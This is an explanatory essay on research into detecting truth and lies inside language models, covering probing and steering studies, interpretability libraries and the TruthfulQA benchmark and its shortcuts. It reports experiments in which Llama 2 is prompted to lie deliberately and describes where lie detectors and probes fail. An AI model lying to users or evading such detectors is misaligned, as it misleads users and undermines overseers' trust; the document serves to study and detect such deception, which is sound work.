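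The normalisation probably failed because the probe behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units. Once the averages have been subtracted, the plain sentences and the negated ones both have an average activation of zero. A linear probe computes *θ* · *x* + *b*, so its average score is *b* for both groups, and it can hardly put nearly all of one group far above the other. A probe with a hidden layer can exploit other differences, such as how the activations are spread. Levinstein and Herrmann tried several versions and report that none did much better, so the low accuracy does not depend on this choice of probe, although their diagnosis may. Marks and Tegmark's results on cities later showed that the method can work on negations with simpler sentences and another layer of the language model.

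### What a probe might find instead of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument has held up better than their numerical results. To train a probe, researchers need sentences that they can label beyond dispute. This excludes "France is hexagonal", any claim about how a higher minimum wage affects employment, and most of the questions for which a lie detector would be useful. In the remaining sentences, many other properties coincide with truth, so a probe that detected "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by scientists" would do just as well on every test of this kind. Where a label is wrong, such a probe might do better than one that detects truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset labels as true the sentence that humans have five senses, which children learn from textbooks.

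Methods without labels escape the restriction on sentences, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logical consistency cannot single out truth either. For any sentence *x* and property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*(*x*)) = 1.

The probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and of its opposite add up to 1, just as those of "true" and "false" do.

The equation is correct, but it is a weaker objection to contrast-consistent search than it seems. The method applies one probe to a sentence and to its negation, and the negation of "*x*" is not the same as "*x* is false or not commonly believed". If a sentence is true but hardly anybody has heard of it, the sentence is not commonly believed and its negation is not true. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore give both a low probability, and the consistency loss would penalise it. This reply doesn't work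 against the example of "believed by most people", because where most people have a view they accept one answer and reject the other. Five months later, Farquhar and colleagues' proof established the objection for yes-or-no features of the question.

Even a probe that is always right might not show what a language model believes. In the same way, a man could forecast share prices accurately by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but they would not be what the uncle believes. Levinstein and Herrmann take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use it for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. High accuracy shows only that the pattern carries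 information, and steering tests whether the model uses it.

Levinstein and Herrmann still reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot have beliefs, since tracking the truth may be a good way to predict words. They regard whether such a system has beliefs as a largely empirical question.

Later researchers took up both parts of the criticism. *Truth is universal* addresses the failure on negated sentences and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) accepts that a probe has not revealed a belief if its outputs are not coherent, and tests whether they are coherent when premises come before a claim. Levinstein and Herrmann had also listed "believed by person X" among the properties that a probe might detect instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski,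 Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 8,916 answers from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tried failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

### How much access to activations adds

If Meta and everyone else had kept their weights closed, researchers could still have looked for lies in the text models write. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) makes it possible to estimate how much worse they would have done. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to detect lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, sometimes under an instruction to deceive, and a wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement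 right. The researchers first gave the detectors only the text of the question and reply, then also a summary of the probabilities the model had given to its words, and then the activations of one layer after another, starting from the output.

Adding the first layer of activations raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. More data did not make up for the lack of activations. The detectors reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. The benefit of activations varied considerably between models, since the text alone gave 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model.

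The advantage shrinks on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Detectors with full access and all the data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model pretending not to know something after the user reveals a harmful purpose. For one kind, a detector using only word probabilities did better than any that also had activations. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

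For lies of a known type, then, access to activations was more useful than thirty times as much data. But Cooney and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Pacchiardi and colleagues that needs no activations. It asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and fits a classifier to the probabilities of the model's answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. Without any open weights, researchers outside the companies would probably have relied on methods like this in 2023, and they would have found no truth directions.

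### 2023 without LLaMA

If Meta had kept LLaMA and Llama 2 to itself but everything else had stayed available, researchers would still have reached the broad finding by April 2023, because contrast-consistent search and the first version of Azaria and Mitchell's paper did not use LLaMA.

The other four main studies all used LLaMA, Llama 2 or models derived from them. In the spring, a small team could instead have used GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, the middle sizes of OPT, Pythia or Flan-T5. Burns and colleagues' figures suggest that a linear direction could have been found in GPT-J, the oldest of these, because logistic regression with labels reached 78% accuracy on it. That is respectable for mixed language tasks, but far from the near-perfect separation that made *The Geometry of Truth* persuasive. Simple sentences about large cities would have helped, as they did for OPT.

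By summer there were better substitutes for LLaMA. Meta compared Llama 2 with Falcon and MPT, two open model families from other developers, so these existed before July. LLaMA's success may have spurred those developers on, and without it their models might have come later or been weaker. But Meta had used public data and a fairly simple idea, training smaller models for longer, which others would probably have tried soon. Marks and Tegmark's paper appeared in October, so they would have had time to switch to another model. Campbell and colleagues' study is the most likely of the autumn papers to have been delayed until 2024, because it needed a large chat model that could lie reliably on instruction, and Llama 2 70B was by far the best open one.

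Without the LLaMA weights, Li and colleagues would have lost the most. They needed a model that gives false answers despite having more accurate information internally, and their paper came out in June, too early to use Falcon or MPT without a delay. They might have published a weaker result on an older model, or the same result some months later. Levinstein and Herrmann would have run their tests on OPT, and defenders of the probes could have blamed the results on the model.

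## The software for reading activations

Downloaded weights are files of numbers, so a researcher who wants to read an activation needs a program that rebuilds the model's layers from those files, runs text through them and returns the output of a chosen layer. To steer the model, the researcher must also be able to change that output before the next layer uses it. By 2023, free libraries could do all of this. The best known in interpretability research was TransformerLens.

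### How a hook works

Most of these libraries rest on PyTorch, a standard Python library for neural networks. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls when a chosen layer finishes. It receives the layer's output, and it can store that output or replace it. In simplified code, with *w* as the truth direction:

```
model = load("llama-7b")
layer = model.layers[15]          # counting starts at 0

# read an activation
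def read(layer, inputs, output):
    saved = output[last_token]

hook = layer.add_hook(read)
model.run("The city of Paris is in France.")
hook.remove()

# add a vector to the activations
def steer(layer, inputs, output):
    return output + 5 * w

hook = layer.add_hook(steer)
model.run("Is Paris in Australia?")
hook.remove()
```

The first function returns nothing, so the run continues as usual. The second returns a new output, which every later layer uses instead of the original. A hook stays in place until someone removes it, so forgetting to remove one that uses the second function will alter all later runs.

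Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a six-line example for Llama-3.1-8B. It sets three numbers inside one layer to 10 while the model processes the last token of "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the continuation, for instance from "truth" to "lie". Model families name their layers differently, but the forum post *auto matching hidden layers in pytorch llms* gives a way to find them automatically.

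### The tools as they stood in 2023

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, maintains a library called Transformers, which downloads a model by name and runs it. Setting `output_hidden_states=True` makes it return the output of every layer, so a team that only wants to fit probes to whole layers doesn't need hooks. The option can't change an activation or separate a layer's output into its parts. Version 4.28.0, from April 2023, added LLaMA and a script for converting Meta's weights (the release notes are in *pypi transformers 4.28.0*). The code change *Add support for Llama 2* (Arthur, 2023) is dated 18 July 2023, the day Meta announced those models.

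Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer, in 2022. He had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, which had an internal tool for this work called Garcon. In the TransformerLens documentation, Nanda recalls that after he left he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He writes that there was plenty of good software for using or training models but very little for examining their internals. His library had hook points at almost every step of the computation and could store all the activations from a run with one command.

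The developers had to write their own version of each model to offer the same hook points in all of them. An early guide, TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, reports support for more than 40 models, all of the GPT type. Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a copy of the library's change history, lists no LLaMA support in the versions up to 1.2.1. Version 1.13.0 fixed a fault in loading LLaMA onto a graphics processor, so some version in between must have added it. According to Safety's later history, version 1.13.0 also let users load Llama 2 directly from Hugging Face and added Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B came out at the end of September 2023, so version 1.13.0 can't be older than that. Support for the 70B chat model of Llama 2 came in version 1.16.0. TransformerLens' announcement of version 2.0 dates other additions in 1.16.0, such as Llama 3, to a new maintainer's first month, April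 2024.

David Bau, whose group is at Northeastern University, published baukit in 2022. It shortens the code for placing hooks in a PyTorch model and collecting what they record. With NNsight, a later library from a team that includes Bau, researchers write experiments as if the activations were ordinary variables. NNsight can also send an experiment to a shared remote server that already has the model in memory.

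| Tool | How it gives access | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | One option returns all layer outputs; PyTorch hooks do the rest | April 2023 | 18 July 2023 |
| TransformerLens | Own version of each model with ready-made hook points | Between versions 1.2.1 and 1.13.0 | Direct loading in 1.13.0, late September 2023 at the earliest; 70B chat in April 2024 |
| baukit | Short commands for hooks in PyTorch models | Needs no separate support | Needs no separate support |
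| NNsight | Experiments written as ordinary PyTorch code, run locally or remotely | Needs no separate support | Needs no separate support |

The choice of library made little difference to speed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed all the options except plain Hugging Face, and a fourth library, pyvene, on three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the four took almost the same time to alter activations, but TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load a model, probably because it converts the weights to its own format.

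### What the main studies used

Research teams often name their tools in the instructions that accompany their code. The clearest example is *honest_llama*, the repository for inference-time intervention, where Li and colleagues strongly recommend baukit to anyone working on the internals of neural networks. They used a baukit function called TraceDict to alter the outputs of attention heads. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Li and colleagues moved the code to pyvene only in September 2024.

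| Study | Software for reading or changing activations |
|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Unconfirmed |
| Azaria and Mitchell | Unconfirmed |
| Inference-time intervention | baukit |
| *Representation Engineering* | Own PyTorch wrapper around each layer, with Hugging Face Transformers |
| *The Geometry of Truth* | Unconfirmed; probably Hugging Face Transformers |
| *Localizing Lying in Llama* | Own PyTorch hooks; TransformerLens only for small models |

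The entry for *Representation Engineering* relies on a copy of Zou and colleagues' code that Floyed adapted for another project in 2024. *Source code for panda_guard* (Floyed, 2024) defines a class that wraps a layer and adds vectors to its output, and a companion file by Floyed builds on Hugging Face's text-generation program. The adaptation may differ from the original in details, but Floyed is unlikely to have replaced TransformerLens with a hand-written wrapper.

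Users of *geometry of truth*, the code for *The Geometry of Truth*, have to supply their own LLaMA weights and run a script that saves the activations. The instructions don't specify which library the script uses. A modified copy of the code, also called *geometry of truth*, includes an earlier version of the instructions, where the weights for the 7B, 13B and 30B models are in a folder named "llama_hf". The name suggests Hugging Face's format, but TransformerLens could start from such files too.

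There is less evidence about which software the first two studies used. TransformerLens can't have been important for contrast-consistent search, because only one of the six models, GPT-J, was of the type it handled. Azaria and Mitchell could have used it, since it supported OPT. But they needed only the output of five layers at one token, which the Hugging Face option returns.

Where the record is clear, the teams used baukit or their own PyTorch code with Hugging Face models. None of the six studies is known to have depended on TransformerLens for its main result, and the library's documentation lists none of them among the research done with it.

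This is less surprising given that Nanda built it for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, step by step, the algorithm a network has learned. Nanda says one attraction of the field is that small models are enough for many problems. But the truth studies needed models that knew a lot of facts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 61% of those since February 2023 used models scoring under 40% on MMLU. LLaMA 13B, Marks and Tegmark's first model, scored 47%.

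### Courses and tutorials

TransformerLens may have mattered more through teaching. In February 2023 Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced Nanda as an independent researcher who was producing resources to help build up the field. Others were doing the same. In January 2023 StefanHex, a participant in the research training scheme SERI MATS, posted a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, promising that readers could learn to do practical work in a weekend. They needed only a free account on Google Colab, which runs code on Google's computers.

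The tutorial teaches activation patching on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", the model predicts "Hart". StefanHex runs the same text with the surname "Carroll" and stores the activations. He then reruns the original text, but after the seventh layer he replaces the activation at "Hart" with the one stored for "Carroll". The model now predicts "Carroll", so that activation must have carried the surname. Repeating this at every layer and position maps where the information travels.

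The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, teaches the same methods. Callum McDougall wrote its interpretability exercises, which use TransformerLens and come with solutions and code to copy. *Localizing Lying in Llama*, by Campbell and colleagues, began as an ARENA project. They thank McDougall for advice and EleutherAI for the use of its computers. They also call an attention head's output *z*, the name used in TransformerLens.

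A course can therefore shape a study that hardly uses the course's software. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a post by another SERI MATS trainee in summer 2023, is a similar case. She wrote her own wrappers for the Hugging Face version of Llama 2. When she added activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at layer 14, the model continued "The capital of Germany is" with "the city of Paris".

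### *Localizing Lying in Llama*

Campbell, Ren and Guo studied lying when instructed to in the 70B chat version of Llama 2, using Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. To exclude errors caused by ignorance, they kept only statements that the 7B chat model judged correctly with a probability above 85%.

Campbell and colleagues prompted the model to lie, in one case by telling it that it was "an incorrect, lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence" that always gives the wrong answer. At first the model seemed biased towards "False", because the test looked only at the next token. When asked to lie about a true statement, the model began with "False!", but for a false statement it often began with filler such as "That's simple!" before reaching "true". The researchers fixed this by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With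 such openings, accuracy fell below 5% under the best lying prompts and could exceed 95% under honest prompts. When a prompt told the model to swap "True" and "False" without mentioning lies, the model still judged 81% to 91% of the scientific facts correctly. The 7B and 13B chat models lied poorly under the prompts that worked on the 70B model.

The 70B model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Campbell and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the 128 numbers that each head outputs at the last token, once with an honest prompt and once with a lying one, and then tested each probe on the outputs from the other prompt. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes still worked well, with accuracies reaching 90%. After about layer 23, many failed, some with accuracies as low as 10%, and the honest and lying directions were nearly opposite.

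This fits a model that first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result. But a probe in a late layer may be detecting the answer the model is about to give, which matches the truth under the honest prompt and contradicts it under the lying one. Campbell and colleagues' measurements support this explanation for the last layers, since most of the attention heads' direct effect on the choice between "True" and "False" occurs in layers 45 to 75. The measurements don't show whether the representation that flips is of truth, of the intention to lie, or of the answer itself.

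Campbell and colleagues tested this more directly with patching. They ran the honest prompt, stored the heads' outputs, and copied them into the last 25 tokens of a run with the lying prompt, five layers at a time. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy on scientific facts from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the patch on 50 statements, leaving out one of the 320 heads in these layers each time. Leaving out most heads made no difference, but accuracy fell when any one of 46 was missing. Patching only those 46, 0.9% of the model's heads, worked better than patching all 320 and raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83%.

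The table shows accuracy by topic for the pair of prompts used to choose the heads. The last column shows the reverse experiment, which copies from the lying run into the honest one.

| Topic | Honest | Lying | Lying, patched | Honest, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
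| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

The 50 statements used to select the heads were all about scientific facts, so the other five topics are a fairer test. Patching improved accuracy on every topic, but the model still gave more wrong answers than right ones on inventions and elements. With a different lying prompt and opening, patching the same 46 heads brought accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics. When the prompt told the model to answer "in an inaccurate manner", patching them brought accuracy on scientific facts to only 42–74%, depending on the opening.

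The result also depended on which tokens were patched. Patching only the last token raised accuracy on scientific facts to just 9%, while patching the last 10 raised it to 35%, the last 15 to 70% and the last 20 to 81%. The prewritten opening is about a dozen tokens long, so much of the effect seems to come from tokens near the boundary between the question and the reply.

In a separate check, Campbell and colleagues used LEACE, a method with free code from EleutherAI, to remove the information about truth that a linear probe could read, again from five layers at a time. For most groups of layers, removing it had little effect on accuracy. Layers 19 to 23 were one of the two groups where removing it reduced accuracy most.

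There is good evidence that these layers matter for instructed lying, since three methods identified them. It is much less clear whether the 46 heads control honesty in general. The honest run had processed the same statement, so the patch may have copied that run's classification of the statement as true or false rather than a general tendency to be honest. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem in their main intervention by adding a direction derived from other statements.

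Campbell and colleagues mostly used their own software. According to the instructions published with their code, the patching uses PyTorch hooks through a class they wrote. The code uses TransformerLens only in a class for small models, and that class couldn't split a model across several graphics processors. The 70B model needs 140 GB of memory, too much for a single A100. TransformerLens added support for that model about five months after the paper came out.

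### What the tools can do now

For years, TransformerLens's main weakness was still that every model had to be rewritten for it. Larson (2026), the library's maintainer, explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models lagged behind the field and that any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and attaches uniform hook points to it, much as the truth teams had done by hand for single models. It launched with 48 model architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2.0, and the current documentation lists more than 50 architecture families and over 9,000 models. At launch it could not yet split a model across several processors, a limit that Campbell and colleagues had also run into. Larson was also working on a tool that has Claude draft the code for each new architecture.

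### If the libraries had not existed

Without baukit and TransformerLens, a team would have had to write a hook, store its output and remove it. Reading one layer of one model this way would probably take someone who knows PyTorch an afternoon. Changing individual attention heads takes longer, because the programmer has to find the point where their outputs are still separate. Campbell and colleagues' project was near the upper end of the effort required. Three students wrote their own code to patch a 70B model and to store activations too large to keep in memory at once, and still finished within four months of Llama 2's release.

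Shared code also prevents mistakes. A reader of the post on Llama 2 who was new to PyTorch tried to reproduce its numbers by calling the attention part of a layer directly, and failed until he realised he had skipped the normalisation before it. Such an error could easily weaken a probe without any warning.

Hugging Face Transformers would have been harder to replace. Burns and colleagues tested six models from several developers, and getting each one to run from its original code might have taken weeks. A team interested only in LLaMA would have needed Transformers less, because Meta published its own PyTorch code for running the model, and a researcher could have added a line to save each layer's output. Transformers and PyTorch's hooks made the work easier, but both were already several years old in 2023, and a team could have used them on GPT-J in 2021.

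## TruthfulQA as a shared target

Hooks let a team change a model's activations. To show that the change makes the model's answers more truthful, the team also needs questions that the model gets wrong without it. Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both took these questions from TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in September 2021.

### Questions that invite false answers

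The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote all of them to draw out what *TruthfulQA* calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. For example, GPT-3 answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. It also gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the right answer is 152,643), but that was a different kind of error because it wasn't repeating something people commonly write.

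To build TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped the ones it consistently got right. This left 437 questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by saying "No comment" every time. The main track, in which the model writes a sentence in reply, therefore has a second score for whether the answer is informative. Having people judge these answers was expensive, so the researchers also fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters on about 22,000 labelled answers. The resulting model, GPT-judge, matched human judgments 90–96% of the time on answers from models not represented in its training data.

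In the multiple-choice track, the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each of several prepared answers, instead of having the model write its own. In MC1, the version that later studies mostly used, only one answer is correct, and the model gets the point if it assigns that answer the highest probability.

A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers 94% of the time. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, did so 58% of the time, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

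Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA. The largest model in the family that includes GPT-J was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's answer was only "You smash a mirror", while the largest's was seven years of bad luck. To check that odd wording was not the cause, Lin, Hilton and Evans changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on these questions.

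### From false answers to activations

If models gave false answers only because they lacked the facts, larger models should have scored higher. Lin, Hilton and Evans concluded that making models larger was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than training them to do something other than imitate text. Their results don't show whether a model had learned only the misconception or represented the true answer and still produced the popular one.

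A model's answers alone can't show whether it really "knows" an answer it doesn't give. In a footnote, Lin, Hilton and Evans remark that this would be hard to decide systematically with the interpretability research of the time. Researchers who could read activations now had a problem to work on. Li and colleagues compared how often LLaMA-7B answered correctly with how often a probe on its activations could tell true answers from false ones, and found a difference of about 40 percentage points.

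The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the two tasks differ in difficulty. A probe choosing between two labels will be right about half the time by chance, while a model writing its own answer has no such baseline. Still, the comparison gave the team the clear aim of making the model's answers reflect the information the probe had found.

### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues turned the benchmark into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers. The team fitted a linear probe to each of the 1,024 heads, using four-fifths of the pairs, and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy, and a single probe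 on all the heads together reached 84.4%.

These accuracies probably make the probes look somewhat better than they are. Each question has on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so always guessing "false" would score about 56%. Li and colleagues also appear to have split the pairs at random rather than by question. Many of the answers paraphrase one another, so a probe may have been trained on a near copy of a test answer.

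The intervention itself has four steps:

1. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes and keep the best *K*.
2. For each of these heads, find the direction *θ* from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones, scaled to length 1.
3. Measure *σ*, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along *θ*.
4. At every token the model generates, replace the head's output *x* with

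*x*′ = *x* + *α σ θ*.

The model then continues as usual. The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. Because the added vector never changes, it can be stored in the model's weights, so the steered model runs as fast as the original.

Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing *K*, the number of heads to change, or *α*, the number of standard deviations to push each one, so they tried a range of values on 81 questions, a tenth of the benchmark. As *α* grew, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose at first, then fell because the model began answering "I have no comment". They settled on *K* = 48 and *α* = 15, which changes fewer than 5% of the heads but pushes each one far outside its normal range.

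In the table, "true and informative" is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. GPT-judge and a similar model did most of the scoring. The LLaMA-7B rows use 5% of the questions for training or in the prompt. For Alpaca and Vicuna, the team took the directions from half the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Model and method | True and informative | True | Multiple choice |
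|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| with fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| with intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| with examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| with examples and intervention | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| with intervention | 65.1% | 66.6% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| with intervention | 74.0% | 88.6% | 38.9% |

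The intervention doubled Alpaca's score, the result that made the paper well known. On LLaMA-7B, however, putting some of the benchmark's questions and answers into the prompt worked better than the intervention. The work matters more as evidence that a direction found in the activations can change what a model asserts than as a practical remedy.

The choice of direction made a large difference. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the unsteered model scored 30.5%. Steering with a random direction gave 31.2%, the direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS) gave 33.4%, the probe's weights gave 34.8%, and the difference in means gave 42.3%. CCS uses no labels, but that was not the main reason for its small gain, because the probe had labels for every answer and did barely better. Marks and Tegmark found four months later that a direction that classifies well can be poor at steering.

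Li and colleagues then applied the same directions and settings to three other tests, all multiple-choice. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (questions people had typed into Google), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote one plausible false answer for each true one, so chance was 50%. On Natural Questions, the intervention therefore only raised the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

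These gains are much smaller than Alpaca's 33 points, which were measured on written answers. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track, the best direction raised LLaMA-7B by about three points, no more than on Natural Questions or MMLU. By the same kind of measure, then, the effect carried over to other questions fairly well. Li and colleagues did not test written answers outside TruthfulQA, so the assumption that the much larger improvement in written answers would also carry over lacks support.

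### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues used honesty as their main example of an approach they call representation engineering, which means finding directions for high-level concepts and using them to monitor or control a model. Their basic method for finding a direction has three steps.

First, they choose texts and a task that should bring out the concept. For truthfulness, they insert a text into a template that ends "The amount of truthfulness is". For honesty, which is a behaviour, they give the model the same material twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with one to be dishonest. Second, they record activations, at the last token for a concept and at each token of the reply for a behaviour. Third, they subtract one activation in each pair from the other and find the direction along which these differences vary most, which they call a reading vector.

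In the third step, for behaviours, Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference before applying principal component analysis. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, they would all point roughly the same way, and the analysis would remove the direction the team wanted, because it begins by subtracting the average. With half of the differences reversed, the average is close to zero, and honesty becomes the main source of variation.

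The method usually needs 5 to 128 unlabeled examples, plus a few labeled ones for choosing the layer and deciding which end of the direction represents truth. Zou and colleagues used it to pick answers in MC1, taking their reading vectors from three small sets of other questions. They compared it with standard scoring and with asking the model to rate how truthful each answer was.

| Llama 2 chat model | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | Reading vector |
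|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models have better internal models of truth, and that the low standard scores largely reflect dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers it represents as false. The last column only partly supports the first conclusion, since the 13B model did worse than the 7B model. The second conclusion goes well beyond the standard score, which records only which sentence the model gives the highest probability. A false answer can be more probable because its wording is more common, and the model has not asserted it to anyone. Moreover, asking the 13B model for a rating worked about as well as reading its activations.

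To find a vector for honesty itself, the team used true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. The vector distinguished honest runs from dishonest ones with over 90% accuracy on new examples. The team then turned it into a lie detector and tried it on a story in which a student has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade of D-. The detector reacted when the model's answer was to claim a B+. It also reacted to "say that I did better" in a passage where the model only gave reasons for not lying. The direction may therefore partly track the topic of lying.

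The paper's best-known result is a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA. The 13B chat model of Llama 2 went from 35.9% on MC1, its standard score with no intervention, to 54.0%. To get this gain, Zou and colleagues ran the model on each input with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer", then added the difference between the activations, which they call a contrast vector. This vector changes with the question, and the method takes over three times as much computation. Adding a fixed reading vector instead raised the score only to 42.4%. A third method, which trains a small set of extra weights to imitate the contrast vectors, reached 47.5% with almost no extra computation.

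So a single direction could produce about a third of the gain, 6.5 points. Zou and colleagues' test was stricter in one respect than Li and colleagues' main experiment. Zou and colleagues took their fixed reading vector from Alpaca's instruction data and computed the contrast vectors from each test input without using its label, whereas Li and colleagues took both their directions and their settings from labelled TruthfulQA answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans had intended the benchmark for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that giving a model examples would make it look more truthful than it is in practice.

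### How many teams shared the target

TruthfulQA was a common target for two of the six main studies.

| Study | Source of the probe or direction | Role of TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Ten standard language datasets | Cited as motivation |
| Azaria and Mitchell | Their own sentences on six topics | None |
| Inference-time intervention | TruthfulQA | Training, tuning and main test |
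| *Representation Engineering* | Other question sets, instruction data, Azaria and Mitchell's sentences | Main test of truthfulness; also the input for the contrast vectors |
| *The Geometry of Truth* | Its authors' own simple statements | Deliberately avoided |
| *Localizing Lying in Llama* | Azaria and Mitchell's sentences | None |

Azaria and Mitchell's sentences were more widely shared than TruthfulQA. Zou et al. and Campbell et al. both used them, and Marks and Tegmark took 1,200 statements about companies from them for one of their harder tests.

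Marks and Tegmark wanted an alternative to TruthfulQA, which they describe as "intentionally misleading". They were testing whether a model represents truth in the same way across topics and sentence forms, not how well it classifies difficult claims, so they needed statements that the model could almost certainly interpret correctly. If a probe fails on a question about a popular superstition, the model may lack a truth direction, or it may have learned the superstition as fact. They also excluded correct answers to questions from their definition of truth, which rules out TruthfulQA's question-and-answer format.

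The simple statements they chose can't separate truth from common belief. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions on which common belief is false, so it could in principle test Levinstein and Herrmann's objection.

The pattern in the table makes sense given what each kind of experiment requires. A probe needs labelled text about which the model has reliable information. Steering for truthfulness needs questions that the model gets wrong, an easy way to score its answers, and earlier results for comparison. TruthfulQA supplied all three, and it was also appealing because the TruthfulQA paper attributed the errors to imitation rather than ignorance. This explains why two teams presented their steering results as gains on the same benchmark, but not the probing results or steering in general. Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA without TruthfulQA, by changing the model's verdicts on Spanish translations.

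### Shortcuts in the answers

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The wrong answers often paraphrase each other, so if only one answer can be right, the odd one out is a good guess. For example, one question is about the real meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", and three of its four answers are that the song is about drugs.

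Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom helped create the benchmark, responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one true and one false answer to each question. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the new version, so the extra answers in the old one had probably not been helping them. The trick also requires seeing all the answers together. It can't explain the gains found by Li and colleagues, or by Zou and colleagues in their steering tests, because both teams measured the probability of each answer separately.

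A weakness that matters more for probes is that an answer's surface features help predict whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to six such features, including length and the number of negations and hedges. Without using the question, the regression distinguished true answers from false ones in the new version 68.9% of the time. Negation was the strongest predictor. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The right reply to a question about a misconception is often "No", so a classifier can do fairly well by recognising denials.

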